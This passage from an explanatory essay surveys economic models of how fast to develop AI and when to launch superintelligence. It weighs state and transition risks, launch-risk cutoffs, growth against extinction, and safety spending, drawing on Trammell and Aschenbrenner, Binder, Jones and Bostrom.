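The models above treat danger as a state risk. To include transition risk, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate depend on how fast technology is changing:

h = c·A^α·Ȧ^ζ·x^β

The exponent ζ (zeta) measures how strongly the hazard rate depends on the speed of progress. When progress is twice as fast, humanity spends half as long at each level of technology, but the hazard rate during that time is 2^ζ times as high. The risk of passing through each level therefore changes by a factor of 2^(ζ − 1). If ζ is 1, the two effects cancel and speed does not change the risk. This happens if each experiment carries the same risk whether or not others are under way, much as ten rounds of Russian roulette are equally dangerous in an hour or a year. Faster progress is safer if ζ is below 1 and more dangerous if it is above 1. ζ could be above 1 if hurried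 developers test less or if several new technologies interact badly.

These results change if the planner responds to the danger. Faster progress makes each year riskier, so the planner sacrifices more consumption in that year. The table shows how a brief doubling of speed affects the risk at a given level of technology, using the simulation's values for β and γ.

| ζ | Hazard rate before any response | Risk at that level, policy fixed | Risk at that level, planner responds |
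|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.50 | × 0.50 |
| 0.5 | × 1.4 | × 0.71 | × 0.54 |
| 1 | × 2 | × 1 | × 0.57 |
| 2 | × 4 | × 2 | × 0.66 |

With a planner, faster progress becomes harmful only when ζ exceeds 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 for these values. This higher threshold applies only after the planner has begun to sacrifice consumption, which does not happen for another 25 years in the paper's simulation. Until then, the threshold is still 1. According to the paper, the sacrifices start suddenly because of the particular formula used, and a small change to it would let some begin while the hazard rate was still rising.

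The result also relies on safety measures that protect against many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs the same however many laboratories run risky experiments. If two experiments happen at the same time, society pays for one period of monitoring instead of two. Protective equipment is different, because every laboratory needs its own. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this advantage. They conclude only that the effect of speed on transition risk is ambiguous, and that policy can change the conditions under which speed helps.

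With pure transition risk, stopping is the safest choice because the hazard rate falls to zero. If humanity instead slows to half the speed, it still reaches every dangerous technology eventually, and the total risk is the same as at full speed if ζ is 1 and policy is fixed.

The real world contains both kinds of risk, so there may be a best speed. For example, a stretch of development might take a century at today's pace, with a state hazard of 0.1% a year and a transition hazard of 0.025% a year that quadruples whenever speed doubles. The cumulative risk would be 0.125 at today's pace, 0.1 at twice the pace and 0.125 again at four times the pace, so doubling the pace would be best. If the transition hazard at today's pace were 0.4% a year instead, halving the pace would be best. In this example, humanity should speed up if the state hazard is greater than the transition hazard and slow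 down if it is smaller.

A newer version of the paper, by Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), centres on this best speed, and its abstract states that the growth rate with the lowest risk "is typically positive and may easily be high". 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a commentary on a business blog, quotes a passage saying that this rate can be finite if danger rises more than proportionally with the pace of experimentation, but is above zero as long as there is any state risk. Faster growth makes people both richer and safer until it reaches that rate, after which they have to choose between more wealth and more safety.

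For AI, the important comparison is between the danger of launching it and all other dangers. Bostrom judged in *Superintelligence* that the others were comparatively small. *Superintelligence 27* reports Kenzi Amodei's reply that something must stop nearly all planets from producing a civilisation that spreads through space, since we see no sign of one around some 10^22 visible stars. The obstacle probably isn't AI of the kind Bostrom fears, because an AI that destroyed its makers and then colonised the galaxy would be just as visible as they would have been. If the obstacle lies ahead of us, it is therefore more likely to be some other danger, perhaps one that comes before superintelligence. But it may lie behind us, for example in the origin of life. One commenter thinks this more likely because the known dangers do not look nearly deadly enough to stop almost every civilisation.

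### Whether the danger will pass

Thorstad doubts that we are in the kind of time of perils that would make survival so valuable. The danger would have to fall both soon and very far. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction every century forever, its expected future is only four more centuries, and reducing this century's risk by a tenth adds only a tenth of a century to that. If the danger lasts for two centuries and then falls to 0.1% a century, the same reduction adds 16 centuries. If it lasts for twenty centuries before falling, the reduction adds less than half a century, because humanity would probably not survive that long whatever we do now.

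Those who think risk is high today usually argue that new technology has given people unprecedented means of destruction. Thorstad argues that the same reasoning suggests even greater danger later, because future technology will be more powerful. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad replies that neither explains how this would reduce risk enough. A world government, for example, would take account of harm to everyone, but several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's population. Uniting the world would give their leaders at most twenty times as many people to protect, and Thorstad thinks risk would need to fall by far more than that could achieve.

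Space settlement faces a similar objection. It would protect humanity against asteroids and supervolcanoes, but these are a tiny part of the risk that worries Ord and others. An AI able to take control of the Earth could probably overpower a colony on Mars. Settlements around distant stars might be safe, but they won't exist for many millennia.

Thorstad considers the economic argument one of the best available, but his detailed criticism addresses an earlier model that Aschenbrenner published alone in 2020. In that model, danger increases with consumption and decreases with the output of a separate safety sector. Thorstad objects that the most feared dangers, such as rogue AI and bioterrorism, come from advances in technology, not consumption. The 2024 model makes the hazard rate depend directly on technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner write in a footnote that they believe it withstands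 this criticism. They accept Thorstad's complaint, made in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), that people have mostly asserted the time of perils hypothesis without much defence.

The new model answers the objection about consumption, but by making β greater than α, it assumes rather than shows that enough spending can always buy safety. Aschenbrenner conceded in the 2020 abstract that, under less favourable assumptions, it may be impossible to avert an eventual catastrophe.

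Thorstad also objects that real governments do not behave like the planner. Safety from extinction benefits the whole world, so each country would prefer others to pay for it, and politicians facing the next election have little reason to spend money on distant dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that bad policy could weaken or even reverse their result, but argue that the failure would have to be severe and lasting, because otherwise growth still leads people to pay for more safety sooner. This argument is reasonable for a danger that builds up over centuries, but less reassuring for a launch that might happen within a few years, when a temporary failure could be enough.

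If Thorstad is right and the danger never passes, the chance of surviving forever in the simple model is zero, so speed cannot reduce it. But how long humanity has left then matters, and speed can shorten that time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show this can happen in their own model when γ is below 1. A society that stopped growing when its hazard rate was 0.01% a year could expect to last 10,000 years, whereas one that grew quickly until its hazard rate settled at 0.5% could expect about 200. Doubts about the time of perils therefore weaken the case for haste.

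Thorstad deliberately leaves out one argument for the hypothesis, which is that AI might itself end the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage existential risks. The safety case for an early launch depends mainly on this possibility, which an economic model of gradual enrichment can neither establish nor rule out.

### Protective technologies first

Speeding up all technology equally is very different from speeding up the technologies that protect us. Ord discusses differential progress, which Bostrom calls "differential technological development" when it is applied to technology alone. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's basic result covers only the case where all technology speeds up equally, and they think that supporting vaccines while discouraging the engineering of pathogens may well do more good than speeding up or slowing down all research.

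A simple example shows why the order in which technologies arrive matters. Suppose terrorists will be able to engineer a deadly pathogen in ten years, and vaccines that can stop it will be ready in twenty. In the decade between, the hazard rate is 0.5% a year, which adds 0.05 to the cumulative risk. Doubling the pace of all research would bring the pathogen in five years and the vaccines in ten, halving the added risk to 0.025. Bringing only the vaccines forward by ten years would remove the gap. But speeding up only the research that terrorists could use, so that the pathogen arrives in five years and the vaccines still take twenty, would raise the added risk to 0.075.

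It is not always obvious which technologies are protective. Thorstad notes that Ord and others oppose developing a system for deflecting asteroids now, because it could also steer an asteroid towards the Earth. They think mining and military uses would make this more likely than the system being used to prevent an impact. Similarly, research on diseases can help people make both vaccines and weapons.

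Some commentators have treated Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper as a case for speeding up AI. *AI acceleration*, an article in the newsletter Faster, Please!, concludes that slowing AI progress "may be the biggest risk of all". 2PM likewise argues that people escape risk by outrunning it. But making AI more capable without equal progress on controlling it is an unbalanced acceleration, which brings the dangers forward without the safeguards against them.

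According to *Superintelligence 27*, Bostrom thinks faster progress in computer hardware is probably bad on the impersonal view. It would bring superintelligence sooner and let developers build it by brute force, with less understanding of how it works. It could also make the final transition quicker and allow smaller, less careful projects to compete. Research on how to control AI has these drawbacks only to the extent that it also makes AI more capable.

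The order in which dangerous technologies arrive can favour launching superintelligence earlier. Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that if AI and advanced nanotechnology are both coming, it would be better for AI to come first. A well-controlled superintelligence could help make nanotechnology safe, whereas nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safe. Humanity would have to survive both dangers if nanotechnology came first, but may avoid most of the danger from nanotechnology if AI comes first and goes well. Delaying nanotechnology, if that were possible, would secure the same order without hurrying AI.

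## One dangerous step and when to take it

In 2021 Binder published a short model, which Bostrom describes as "minimalist", for deciding when to launch superintelligence if the only aim is to maximise humanity's chance of surviving to fulfil its potential. Until the launch, humanity faces a background hazard h. A successful launch ends all danger for good, and a failed one causes extinction. The model assumes that anyone who tries to build superintelligence will manage it. Binder notes that this is less restrictive than it looks, because an attempt that produces no superintelligence, with little loss, leaves humanity in the same position as before.

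### The condition for waiting

To succeed at time t, humanity must survive until then and the launch must go well. If the hazard is constant and launch risk falls at the rate r, the chance of success is

W(t) = e^(−ht) · (1 − p0·e^(−rt))

Waiting lowers the first factor and raises the second. Differentiating gives

dW/dt = e^(−ht) · [r·p − h·(1 − p)]

where p is the launch risk at time t. The term r·p is the rate at which waiting reduces launch risk. The term h·(1 − p) is the price of waiting: the background hazard, multiplied by the chance that a launch would have succeeded. Waiting pays as long as r·p is the larger of the two, which is the same as

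r·p / (1 − p) > h

The left side is the proportional growth rate of the chance of a safe launch. It shrinks as launch risk falls, so it equals h only once, and that is the best time to launch. Solving for p gives the risk cutoff:

p* = h / (h + r)

Today's launch risk, p0, affects only how long the risk takes to fall to the cutoff, p*, and not the cutoff itself. The wait is ln(p0/p*)/r years, or zero if p0 is already below p*.

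Suppose the background hazard is 0.1% a year and launch risk falls by 10% a year, so that r is 0.105. The cutoff is then a launch risk of 0.94%. At about that level, waiting another year reduces launch risk by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which is about as much risk as the background hazard adds. If launch risk starts at 50%, it takes about 38 years to reach the cutoff, and the chance of success is then 95%, compared with 50% for an immediate launch. The wait would be 22 years from a starting risk of 10% and 44 years from 99%. People who disagree widely about today's danger may therefore disagree by only a couple of decades about the launch date, provided they agree about r. However, someone who puts the danger at 99% probably also expects it to fall more slowly.

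Missing the best date by about a decade does little harm. Launching after 30 or 50 years instead of 38 lowers the chance of success by about half a percentage point. Launching 20 years too early is worse than launching 20 years too late, because it lowers the chance by about 4.5 points rather than about one.

The economist Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, extends the condition to a period in which AI is already dangerous and still improving. Another month of delay lowers the total risk if the protection gained from that month's research, multiplied by the hazard still ahead, exceeds that month's hazard from AI systems already in use. The hazard from existing systems can be much higher late in development than at the start. Gan also points out that nobody has measured how much protection safety research provides. Any value of r, including the 10% a year used here,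 is therefore a judgement.

### Faster progress, lower cutoff, shorter wait

A higher background hazard raises the cutoff, because each year of waiting is more dangerous. At 0.5% a year the cutoff is 4.5%, and humanity should launch after about 23 years instead of 38. Faster safety progress lowers the cutoff, because waiting another year reduces the launch risk by more. Even with the lower cutoff, the table shows that faster progress usually shortens the wait. All rows assume a starting risk of 50% and a background hazard of 0.1% a year.

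| Yearly fall in launch risk | Cutoff | Best wait | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 50% | none | 50% |
| 0.3% | 25% | 231 years | 60% |
| 1% | 9% | 170 years | 77% |
| 10% | 0.9% | 38 years | 95% |
| 20% | 0.4% | 21 years | 97% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 8 years | 99% |

When progress doubles from 10% to 20% a year, the cutoff falls by about half, but the wait is still shorter because launch risk falls faster. The wait is also short when progress is extremely slow, because waiting then reduces the risk very little. Bostrom finds the same pattern in his own model, where delays are longest when progress is slow but still fast enough to be worth waiting for.

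### Whether humanity has to launch at all

With a constant background hazard, humanity should always launch eventually, because catastrophe is otherwise certain. Even a launch with a 90% risk is better than never launching. Binder shows that this also holds for a varying hazard, as long as it never drops below some fixed positive level.

The same reasoning limits how long it can make sense to wait. An immediate launch succeeds with probability 1 − p0, so it makes no sense to wait so long that the chance of surviving until launch falls below that, even if the launch would then be perfectly safe. The limit is ln(1/(1 − p0))/h years. For a launch risk of 50% and a hazard of 0.1% a year, it is 693 years, however safety research progresses.

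The case for launching eventually is weaker if the hazard can fall without AI. Ord uses "existential security" to mean that existential risk is low and stays low. According to the EA Forum post *what is existential security*, this requires the yearly risk either to keep trending downwards or to be extremely low and roughly stable. A downward trend also has to be fast enough to keep the cumulative risk finite.

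In the earlier example of a hazard that starts at 0.1% a year and halves every century, humanity has an 87% chance of surviving indefinitely without superintelligence. If launch risk still falls by 10% a year, the declining hazard only lengthens the best wait from 38 years to 40. But it reverses the answer if safety research can't reduce launch risk below 30%. Under a constant hazard, humanity should then launch at once, because its chance of success is 70% now and would be 63% after another century of waiting. If the hazard will keep halving from 0.1%, humanity should not launch, because launching gives a 70% chance of survival and not launching gives 87%. This comparison counts survival without superintelligence as a success, which someone who cares mainly about reaching technological maturity might not accept.

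Natural dangers would remain even if humanity eliminated every danger it creates. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural dangers have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of causing extinction each year. If the background hazard were that size, and launch risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, the cutoff would be about 0.001% and the wait about 102 years. Dividing the hazard by nearly 900 less than triples the wait because launch risk falls so quickly in this example.

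The condition for waiting can give the wrong answer when safety progress halts only temporarily. It compares the current hazard with current progress, so during a lull it favours launching, even if a breakthrough a few years later would have made the wait worthwhile. Binder acknowledges this, and the remedy is to compare the chance of success at all later dates.

### Dangers that do not arrive evenly

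*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes the same comparison with different assumptions. McAleese guesses that superintelligence launched in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower this by about one percentage point. He expects diminishing returns to slow the work, but more researchers and more relevant AI systems to speed it up, so that progress is roughly linear.

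If progress is linear and each year lowers launch risk by one percentage point, waiting is worthwhile until the risk is gone, as long as the background hazard is below 1% a year. Under Binder's assumption, the last few points take decades to remove, and at some stage further waiting is no longer worthwhile. How much risk humanity should finally accept therefore depends heavily on whether the last problems in AI safety are harder than the first.

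McAleese estimates the state risk from nature, nuclear war and environmental damage at 0.003% a year, about 300 times less than the yearly gain from safety research. He thinks humanity could delay superintelligence for 1,000 years without accumulating much risk if it faced no other threats. But he also counts the transition risks of other technologies, above all engineered pandemics. Using Ord's estimates, he puts these risks at about 8% over the century, close to Ord's 10% for AI.

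An 8% risk spread evenly over a century is a hazard of about 0.08% a year, but a new technology may bring most of its danger when it arrives. Suppose one is due in 25 years and carries a one-time 5% risk of extinction, which superintelligence could prevent. With the values of the main example, launching superintelligence just before the technology arrives gives a 94% chance of success, while launching after 38 years gives 91%. The earlier launch is then better, even though it means accepting a launch risk of 3.6%, nearly four times the usual cutoff. If the other technology is due in ten years, launch risk will still be 17% when it arrives, and humanity does better to face the 5% risk first and launch later. McAleese warns that hurrying AI to get ahead of other dangers could cancel the benefit by leaving less time for safety research.

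### Launching for one's own survival

Whoever decides when to launch may face a different hazard from humanity as a whole. A government, for example, can be destroyed in a war that most of humanity survives. Binder suggests that a government threatened by nuclear war might estimate its own hazard at closer to 1% a year, even in fairly peaceful times. If launch risk falls by 10% a year, the government's cutoff is about 9%, more than nine times the cutoff for humanity as a whole.

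Binder calls the result a risk-compensation effect. Suppose launch risk is 12%, so the government is still waiting. Researchers then publish a technique that cuts the risk to 6%. The government launches at once, although humanity would do better to wait until the risk was below 1%. Binder concludes that publishing safety techniques may sometimes increase existential risk.

This requires more than a selfish government, however. Without the technique, the government would have waited only about three years, until launch risk reached 8.7%, and humanity's chance of success would have been 91%. With the technique it is 94%, so publication has still helped, even though the early launch is a missed opportunity. Publication does harm if something else would have prevented the early launch. For example, if a peace agreement two years later would have lowered the government's own hazard to 0.1%, the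 government would have kept waiting for another two decades, and the chance of success would have been about 97%.

In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell considers a company that responds to better safety by deploying a more capable system, much as drivers may go faster in safer cars. Others first do an amount S of safety work, and the company then chooses a level of capability C. The chance of survival is e^(−C/S). Survival is worth C + k to the company, where k is the value it places on life without AI compared with a catastrophe. If S is greater than k, the company's best choice is C = S − k, which makes the chance of survival e^(−(1 − k/S)).

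If k is zero, the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work others do, because the company responds by deploying something more capable, which cancels the safety gain. If k is positive, which Trammell considers more typical, the added capability raises the risk by more than the safety work lowers it. With k at 1, doubling the safety work, S, from 2 to 4 lowers the chance of survival from 61% to 47%. When S is 1 or less, the company deploys nothing dangerous and everyone survives. Similarly, aeroplanes as unreliable as the Wright brothers' prototypes would cause few deaths today, because nobody would fly in them.

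These results depend on the company always having more to gain from greater capability. Once airlines were flying about as much as they wanted to, further safety work made crashes rarer, because they had little to gain from flying recklessly. Trammell expects compensation to be only partial in most cases, and stresses that it usually comes after a delay, during which everyone is safer. One commenter objected that AI developers weren't holding back much for the sake of safety, so better safety would not lead them to do anything they weren't already doing. Trammell agreed that they were holding back little at the time, but thought there was a good chance this would change.

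### Outcomes the model leaves out

Binder's model has no outcome worse than extinction. A launch could instead lead to a future full of suffering, and it is simple to add this possibility. Suppose extinction has a value of 0, success a value of 1, and a failed launch an average value of −L. The cutoff becomes

p* = h / ((h + r)·(1 + L))

If failure is on average as bad as success is good, L is 1 and the cutoff is half as high. In the main example, this adds less than seven years to the wait. The effect is much greater if safety progress stops. Launching is then better than eventual extinction only if launch risk is below 1/(1 + L), which is 50% when L is 1. It is therefore no longer true that every gamble is eventually worth taking.

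The model also gives every success the same value. If waiting gave people time to agree on better institutions, a later success might be worth more. If the value of success rose by 0.1% a year, that would offset a background hazard of 0.1% a year, and waiting would be worthwhile for as long as the value kept rising and launch risk kept falling. If waiting let worse actors gain power, the best launch date would be earlier.

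Finally, Binder gives no value to anything that happens before the launch. This is reasonable if success leads to a future lasting millions of years, but it also means that deaths count only if everyone dies. At today's rate, more than two billion people would die during the 38-year wait in the main example. Bostrom counts those deaths by replacing h with each person's own risk of dying.

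## Faster growth weighed against extinction

Binder's model counts only whether humanity survives, so a launch that makes everyone rich is no better than one that leaves living standards unchanged. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept for faster economic growth. He finds that under common assumptions even unlimited wealth justifies only a small risk, but that longer lives could justify a large one.

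### The value of a year of life

Comparing growth with survival requires a common unit. Economists often derive one from the extra pay that people demand for dangerous work. If 10,000 workers each accept $1,000 for an additional 1-in-10,000 risk of death, they receive $10 million in total for one expected death. This makes the value of a statistical life $10 million, about the figure US government agencies use to assess safety rules. Jones divides this by the 40 years that a typical 40-year-old has left, which values a year of life at $250,000, or roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes annually.

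A year of life can be worth more than a person spends in it because the last dollar spent does less good than the first. The first few thousand dollars buy food and shelter, while the last few thousand may buy a slightly better car. If every dollar did equal good, a year of life would be worth exactly one year's consumption.

In Jones's model, as in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's, how quickly extra consumption loses its value depends on the curvature, γ. Well-being has a ceiling if γ is above 1, but not if γ is exactly 1 (log utility). The table shows the value of a year of life in Jones's model, on a scale where a year at today's average American consumption is worth 6.

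| Consumption compared with today | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 5.3 | 5.0 | 4.5 |
| Same | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| Double | 6.7 | 6.5 | 6.4 |
| Ten times | 8.3 | 6.9 | 6.5 |
| Infinite | no limit | 7.0 | 6.5 |

If γ is 2, infinite wealth would make a year of life only a sixth better than it is now, whereas under log utility the possible improvement has no limit.

### How long to run a dangerous AI

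In Jones's simpler model, people can switch a powerful AI on and off. While it runs, consumption grows at a rate g, and each year there is a probability δ that the AI causes extinction. After T years, consumption has risen from c0 to c0·e^(gT), and humanity has survived with probability e^(−δT). Growth stops when the AI does. To keep the mathematics simple, all the growth and all the danger arrive at the outset. The best running time is the T that maximises

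e^(−δT) · u(c0·e^(gT))

where u(c) is the value of a year of life at consumption c.

Running the AI for another year raises consumption by a fraction g, but with probability δ it ends everything. If a year of life is worth v years' consumption, the gain is g and the expected loss is δ·v. People should therefore keep the AI running until

v(c) = g/δ

The size of the population and the discount rate don't matter here, because they multiply the gain and the loss equally.

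Suppose the AI brings 10% annual growth, five times the usual American rate, at a 1% annual risk of extinction. The ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is then 10. A year of life is worth six years' consumption today (v = 6), so people should run the AI until it is worth ten. With log utility, this takes 40 years, during which consumption rises 55-fold and the chance of extinction is one in three. If γ is 2, the marginal utility of consumption falls faster, and it takes only 4.5 years. Consumption rises by 57%, and the chance of extinction is 4%. Well-being rises only from 6 to about 6.4 in that time, but extra consumption becomes so much less useful that people would give up far more of it to live another year.

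If the yearly extinction risk from AI doubles to 2%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so people should switch the AI off at once, even with log utility. Jones made up both risk figures to show how sensitive the answer is to the risk. For any γ of 1 or more, 10% growth is not worth it if the yearly risk exceeds about 1.7% (10% divided by 6).

Even when the AI is worth running, the benefit can be small. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, running it for 4.5 years raises expected well-being by 1.4% compared with never switching it on. With log utility, the best choice raises it by 12%.

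Poorer people would want to run the AI for longer than richer people. With γ at 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at 2.5 years of their own consumption and would want to run the AI for more than 11 years. Someone who consumes twice the average values it at 13 years of their own consumption, already above the stopping point of 10, and would switch the AI off immediately.

 

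### A single launch

Jones's other model is closer to the launch of superintelligence. The AI carries a one-time launch risk and no danger afterwards, and consumption grows by 2% a year even without it. The risk cutoff is

p* = 1 − U(without AI) / U(with AI)

where U is the expected well-being of everyone alive, added up over all future years. Later years count for less. In the main case, each year has about 2% less weight than the one before, half of it because 1% of people die each year.

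With γ at 2, U is 325 without AI. If a successful launch raises growth to 10%, U becomes 341.7, so the cutoff is 4.9%. If it makes consumption infinite at once, which Jones calls a singularity, U is 350 and the cutoff is still only 7.1%. The cutoffs are low because people are already close to the most utility that consumption can give them, and ordinary growth would close much of the remaining gap. But if AI brings 10% growth and also halves the death rate, U is 458 and the cutoff rises to 29%.

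| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

### Why longer lives change the answer

When γ is 2, wealth can raise the value of a year from 6 to at most 7, whereas a longer life adds whole years. Halving the death rate from 1% to 0.5% doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. With future years discounted at 1%, the shorter life counts as 50 years and the longer one as about 67. A 25% risk of losing everything would cancel that gain. Most of the 29% cutoff comes from longer lives, since halving the death rate with no extra growth would give a cutoff of 26%.

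Jones describes the risk of extinction and the ordinary risk of death as "in the same units". A person who avoids cancer but then dies in an AI catastrophe is no better off. This approach treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse than that, which would lower the cutoffs. Whether they are right depends on whose interests count.

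Giving more weight to the future can raise or lower the cutoff. If AI brings only wealth, the cutoff falls because there is more to lose from extinction. With γ at 2 and infinite consumption, cutting the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points lowers the cutoff from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the cutoff approaches zero as discounting disappears. This agrees with Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste*. If AI also halves the death rate, the same change in the discount rate raises the cutoff from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

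Part of this increase comes from population growth. The model holds the birth rate fixed, so a lower death rate makes the population grow faster forever. In another of Jones's examples, the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. Without discounting, the cutoff is then 50%.

Both figures also assume that medicine would never halve the death rate without AI. If ordinary research would do so fifty years later, the 91% cutoff falls to 22%. In the example with fixed births and no discounting, the cutoff falls to zero, because fifty years of shorter lives are negligible beside an endless future. The 29% cutoff in the main case falls less, to about 20%. Longer lives are therefore a strong reason for moving faster mainly for people who care most about the next century or so.

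### Whether well-being has a ceiling

The low cutoffs for wealth depend on γ being well above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5 as their central value, which would give a cutoff of 10% for faster growth alone. In *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*, Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, points to evidence for a much lower γ. He notes that the value people place on their lives rises no faster than their incomes, and often more slowly. In Jones's framework, that implies a γ of about 0.3 to 0.8, which means that well-being has no ceiling.

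A value in that range has strange consequences. If γ is 0.5, growth is 10% and the yearly extinction risk is 1%, people should never switch the AI off, even though extinction eventually becomes almost certain, because the possible wealth grows faster than the chance of surviving to enjoy it shrinks. Jones finds it unappealing that, for any γ of 1 or less, infinite consumption justifies every risk short of certain extinction. This is a reason to doubt the extrapolation, but it doesn't invalidate the evidence from pay for dangerous jobs. That evidence shows how people trade small risks for modest sums, and it may be a poor guide to risking everyone's lives for unlimited wealth.

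Even if there is a ceiling today on how much consumption can improve welfare, new products could raise it. Trammell's *New Products and Long Term Welfare* imagines a society whose only consumer good is the horse. Its economists might have found that extra horses soon stop making people much happier, but they could not have learned from this how valuable medicines or telephones would be. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) gives the example of Nathan Rothschild, who was enormously wealthy but died of an infection in 1836.

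Trammell and Jones infer changes in living standards from how much people will pay to avoid dying. They estimate that lifetime well-being in the United States has risen more than fivefold since 1940, whereas the usual method implies that it has roughly doubled. But according to their abstract, using an interest rate four percentage points above the Treasury bill rate would turn the increase into a fall of more than half.

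A higher ceiling could greatly increase the extinction risk worth taking. If living standards would otherwise stay as they are, moving at once from 6 to a ceiling of 7 justifies a 14% risk, and moving at once to a ceiling of 14 justifies a 57% risk. But people would also invent new products without AI, so the only products that count in AI's favour are those it brings sooner and those nobody would otherwise invent.

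New products also weaken the argument that growth makes societies safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect people to spend more on safety as consumption loses its appeal. But Trammell argues in a 2023 abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), that standard models overstate how far growth will lead people to give up consumption for other things.

The growth may come late. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back the whole economy. The dangers may come sooner, because an attacker needs to exploit only one weakness. If 10% growth began twenty years after the launch, the cutoff with γ at 2 would fall from 4.9% to 2.3%.

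### Pausing to make the AI safer

Jones bases his cutoffs on a comparison between launching now and never launching. He notes that waiting may be better while the risk can still be lowered. In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs* (2024), Tom Houlden adds pauses and ordinary growth to the model in which people can switch the AI off.

Ordinary growth without AI greatly reduces the best running time. Suppose AI brings 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk of extinction. If consumption grows by 2% a year whenever the AI is off, the best running time falls from 37 years to 15 when γ is just above 1, and from 4.5 years to zero when γ is 2. People who will become richer anyway have less reason to take the risk. The effect is smaller if AI brings 30% growth.

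Houlden then assumes 30% growth and a yearly risk that starts at 1% and falls by about 10% for each year of pausing. A pause of five years would lower the yearly risk to 0.6%, and one of thirteen years would lower it to 0.27%. The risk falls only if people do safety research during the pause. Discounting makes waiting less attractive, much as the background hazard does in Binder's model. The original results favoured a pause only when γ was close to 1.

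In August 2025, Houlden added a correction. The original code had found local optima rather than the best choices overall, and the corrected version recommends pauses in cases where the original recommended none. With γ at 2 and a discount rate of 2%, for example, the best pause is about 14 years, after which people would run the AI for six years instead of two and a half. Pausing would raise expected well-being by only about 1% compared with starting immediately.

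Houlden also reported that a six-month pause would usually be slightly harmful. In the example above, even a one-year pause helps a little, so the six-month result may need rechecking too.

### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to reduce the risk. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of around 0.3%. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. This calculation counts only people already alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, likewise argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to the distant future.

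In the main case, Jones assumes that the risk of extinction at the end of a decade is 1% and that spending could eliminate half of it. Optimal spending in the model is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran ten million simulations, varying the risk, the value of life and how well spending works. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%, mostly because the risk was tiny or spending did little to reduce it.

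The paper is now a chapter of *The Economics of Transformative AI*, and the chapter's abstract still supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most scenarios. Jones told Stanford's business school (Gilson 2026) that this would be more than $310 billion a year, and that the right amount is far above current spending.

The larger spending recommendations are hard to reconcile with the value of life they assume. In the main case, spending a year's GDP would lower the risk from 1% to 0.75%. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. The recommended spending is nevertheless more than a year and a half of GDP over the decade. The model appears to count ten years of lost consumption as one. Counting all ten would reduce the recommendation in the main case to zero. If the risk were 5%, which was the median answer to one question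 in a survey of AI researchers that Jones cites, the recommendation would be about 8% of GDP a year.

In slides from August 2025, Jones calls a smaller safety programme of $100 billion, about a third of 1% of GDP, straightforward to justify. It would cost roughly $300 per American, so it would be worthwhile if it lowered each person's risk of death by just 0.003 percentage points. Whether it would do so depends on what the money could buy. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the danger also affect how AI develops, so it is difficult to treat safety spending and the pace of AI as separate choices.

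## The best launch date for people alive today

In Jones's model, people would accept a far greater risk of extinction for longer lives than for faster growth. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom assumes a much larger gain in lifespan than Jones did and calculates which launch date would give people now alive the most years of life on average. If safety research lowers launch risk by 10% a year, the best date in his basic model is never more than 16 years away, even if a launch today would almost certainly kill everyone. Bostrom explores what follows from this person-affecting view without claiming that it is correct.

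### Surgery for a fatal illness

Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who could have bypass surgery. Without it, the patient can expect to live several more months, with a small daily risk of a fatal heart attack that adds up over time. Surgery carries a much higher risk of immediate death, but success would bring many more years in better health. The patient could also wait for a more skilful surgeon, and might die while waiting.

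In this comparison, the disease is ageing and every other ordinary cause of death, the operation is launching superintelligence, and waiting for a better surgeon is allowing more time for safety research. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies. Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", because most people alive today have only a few decades left.

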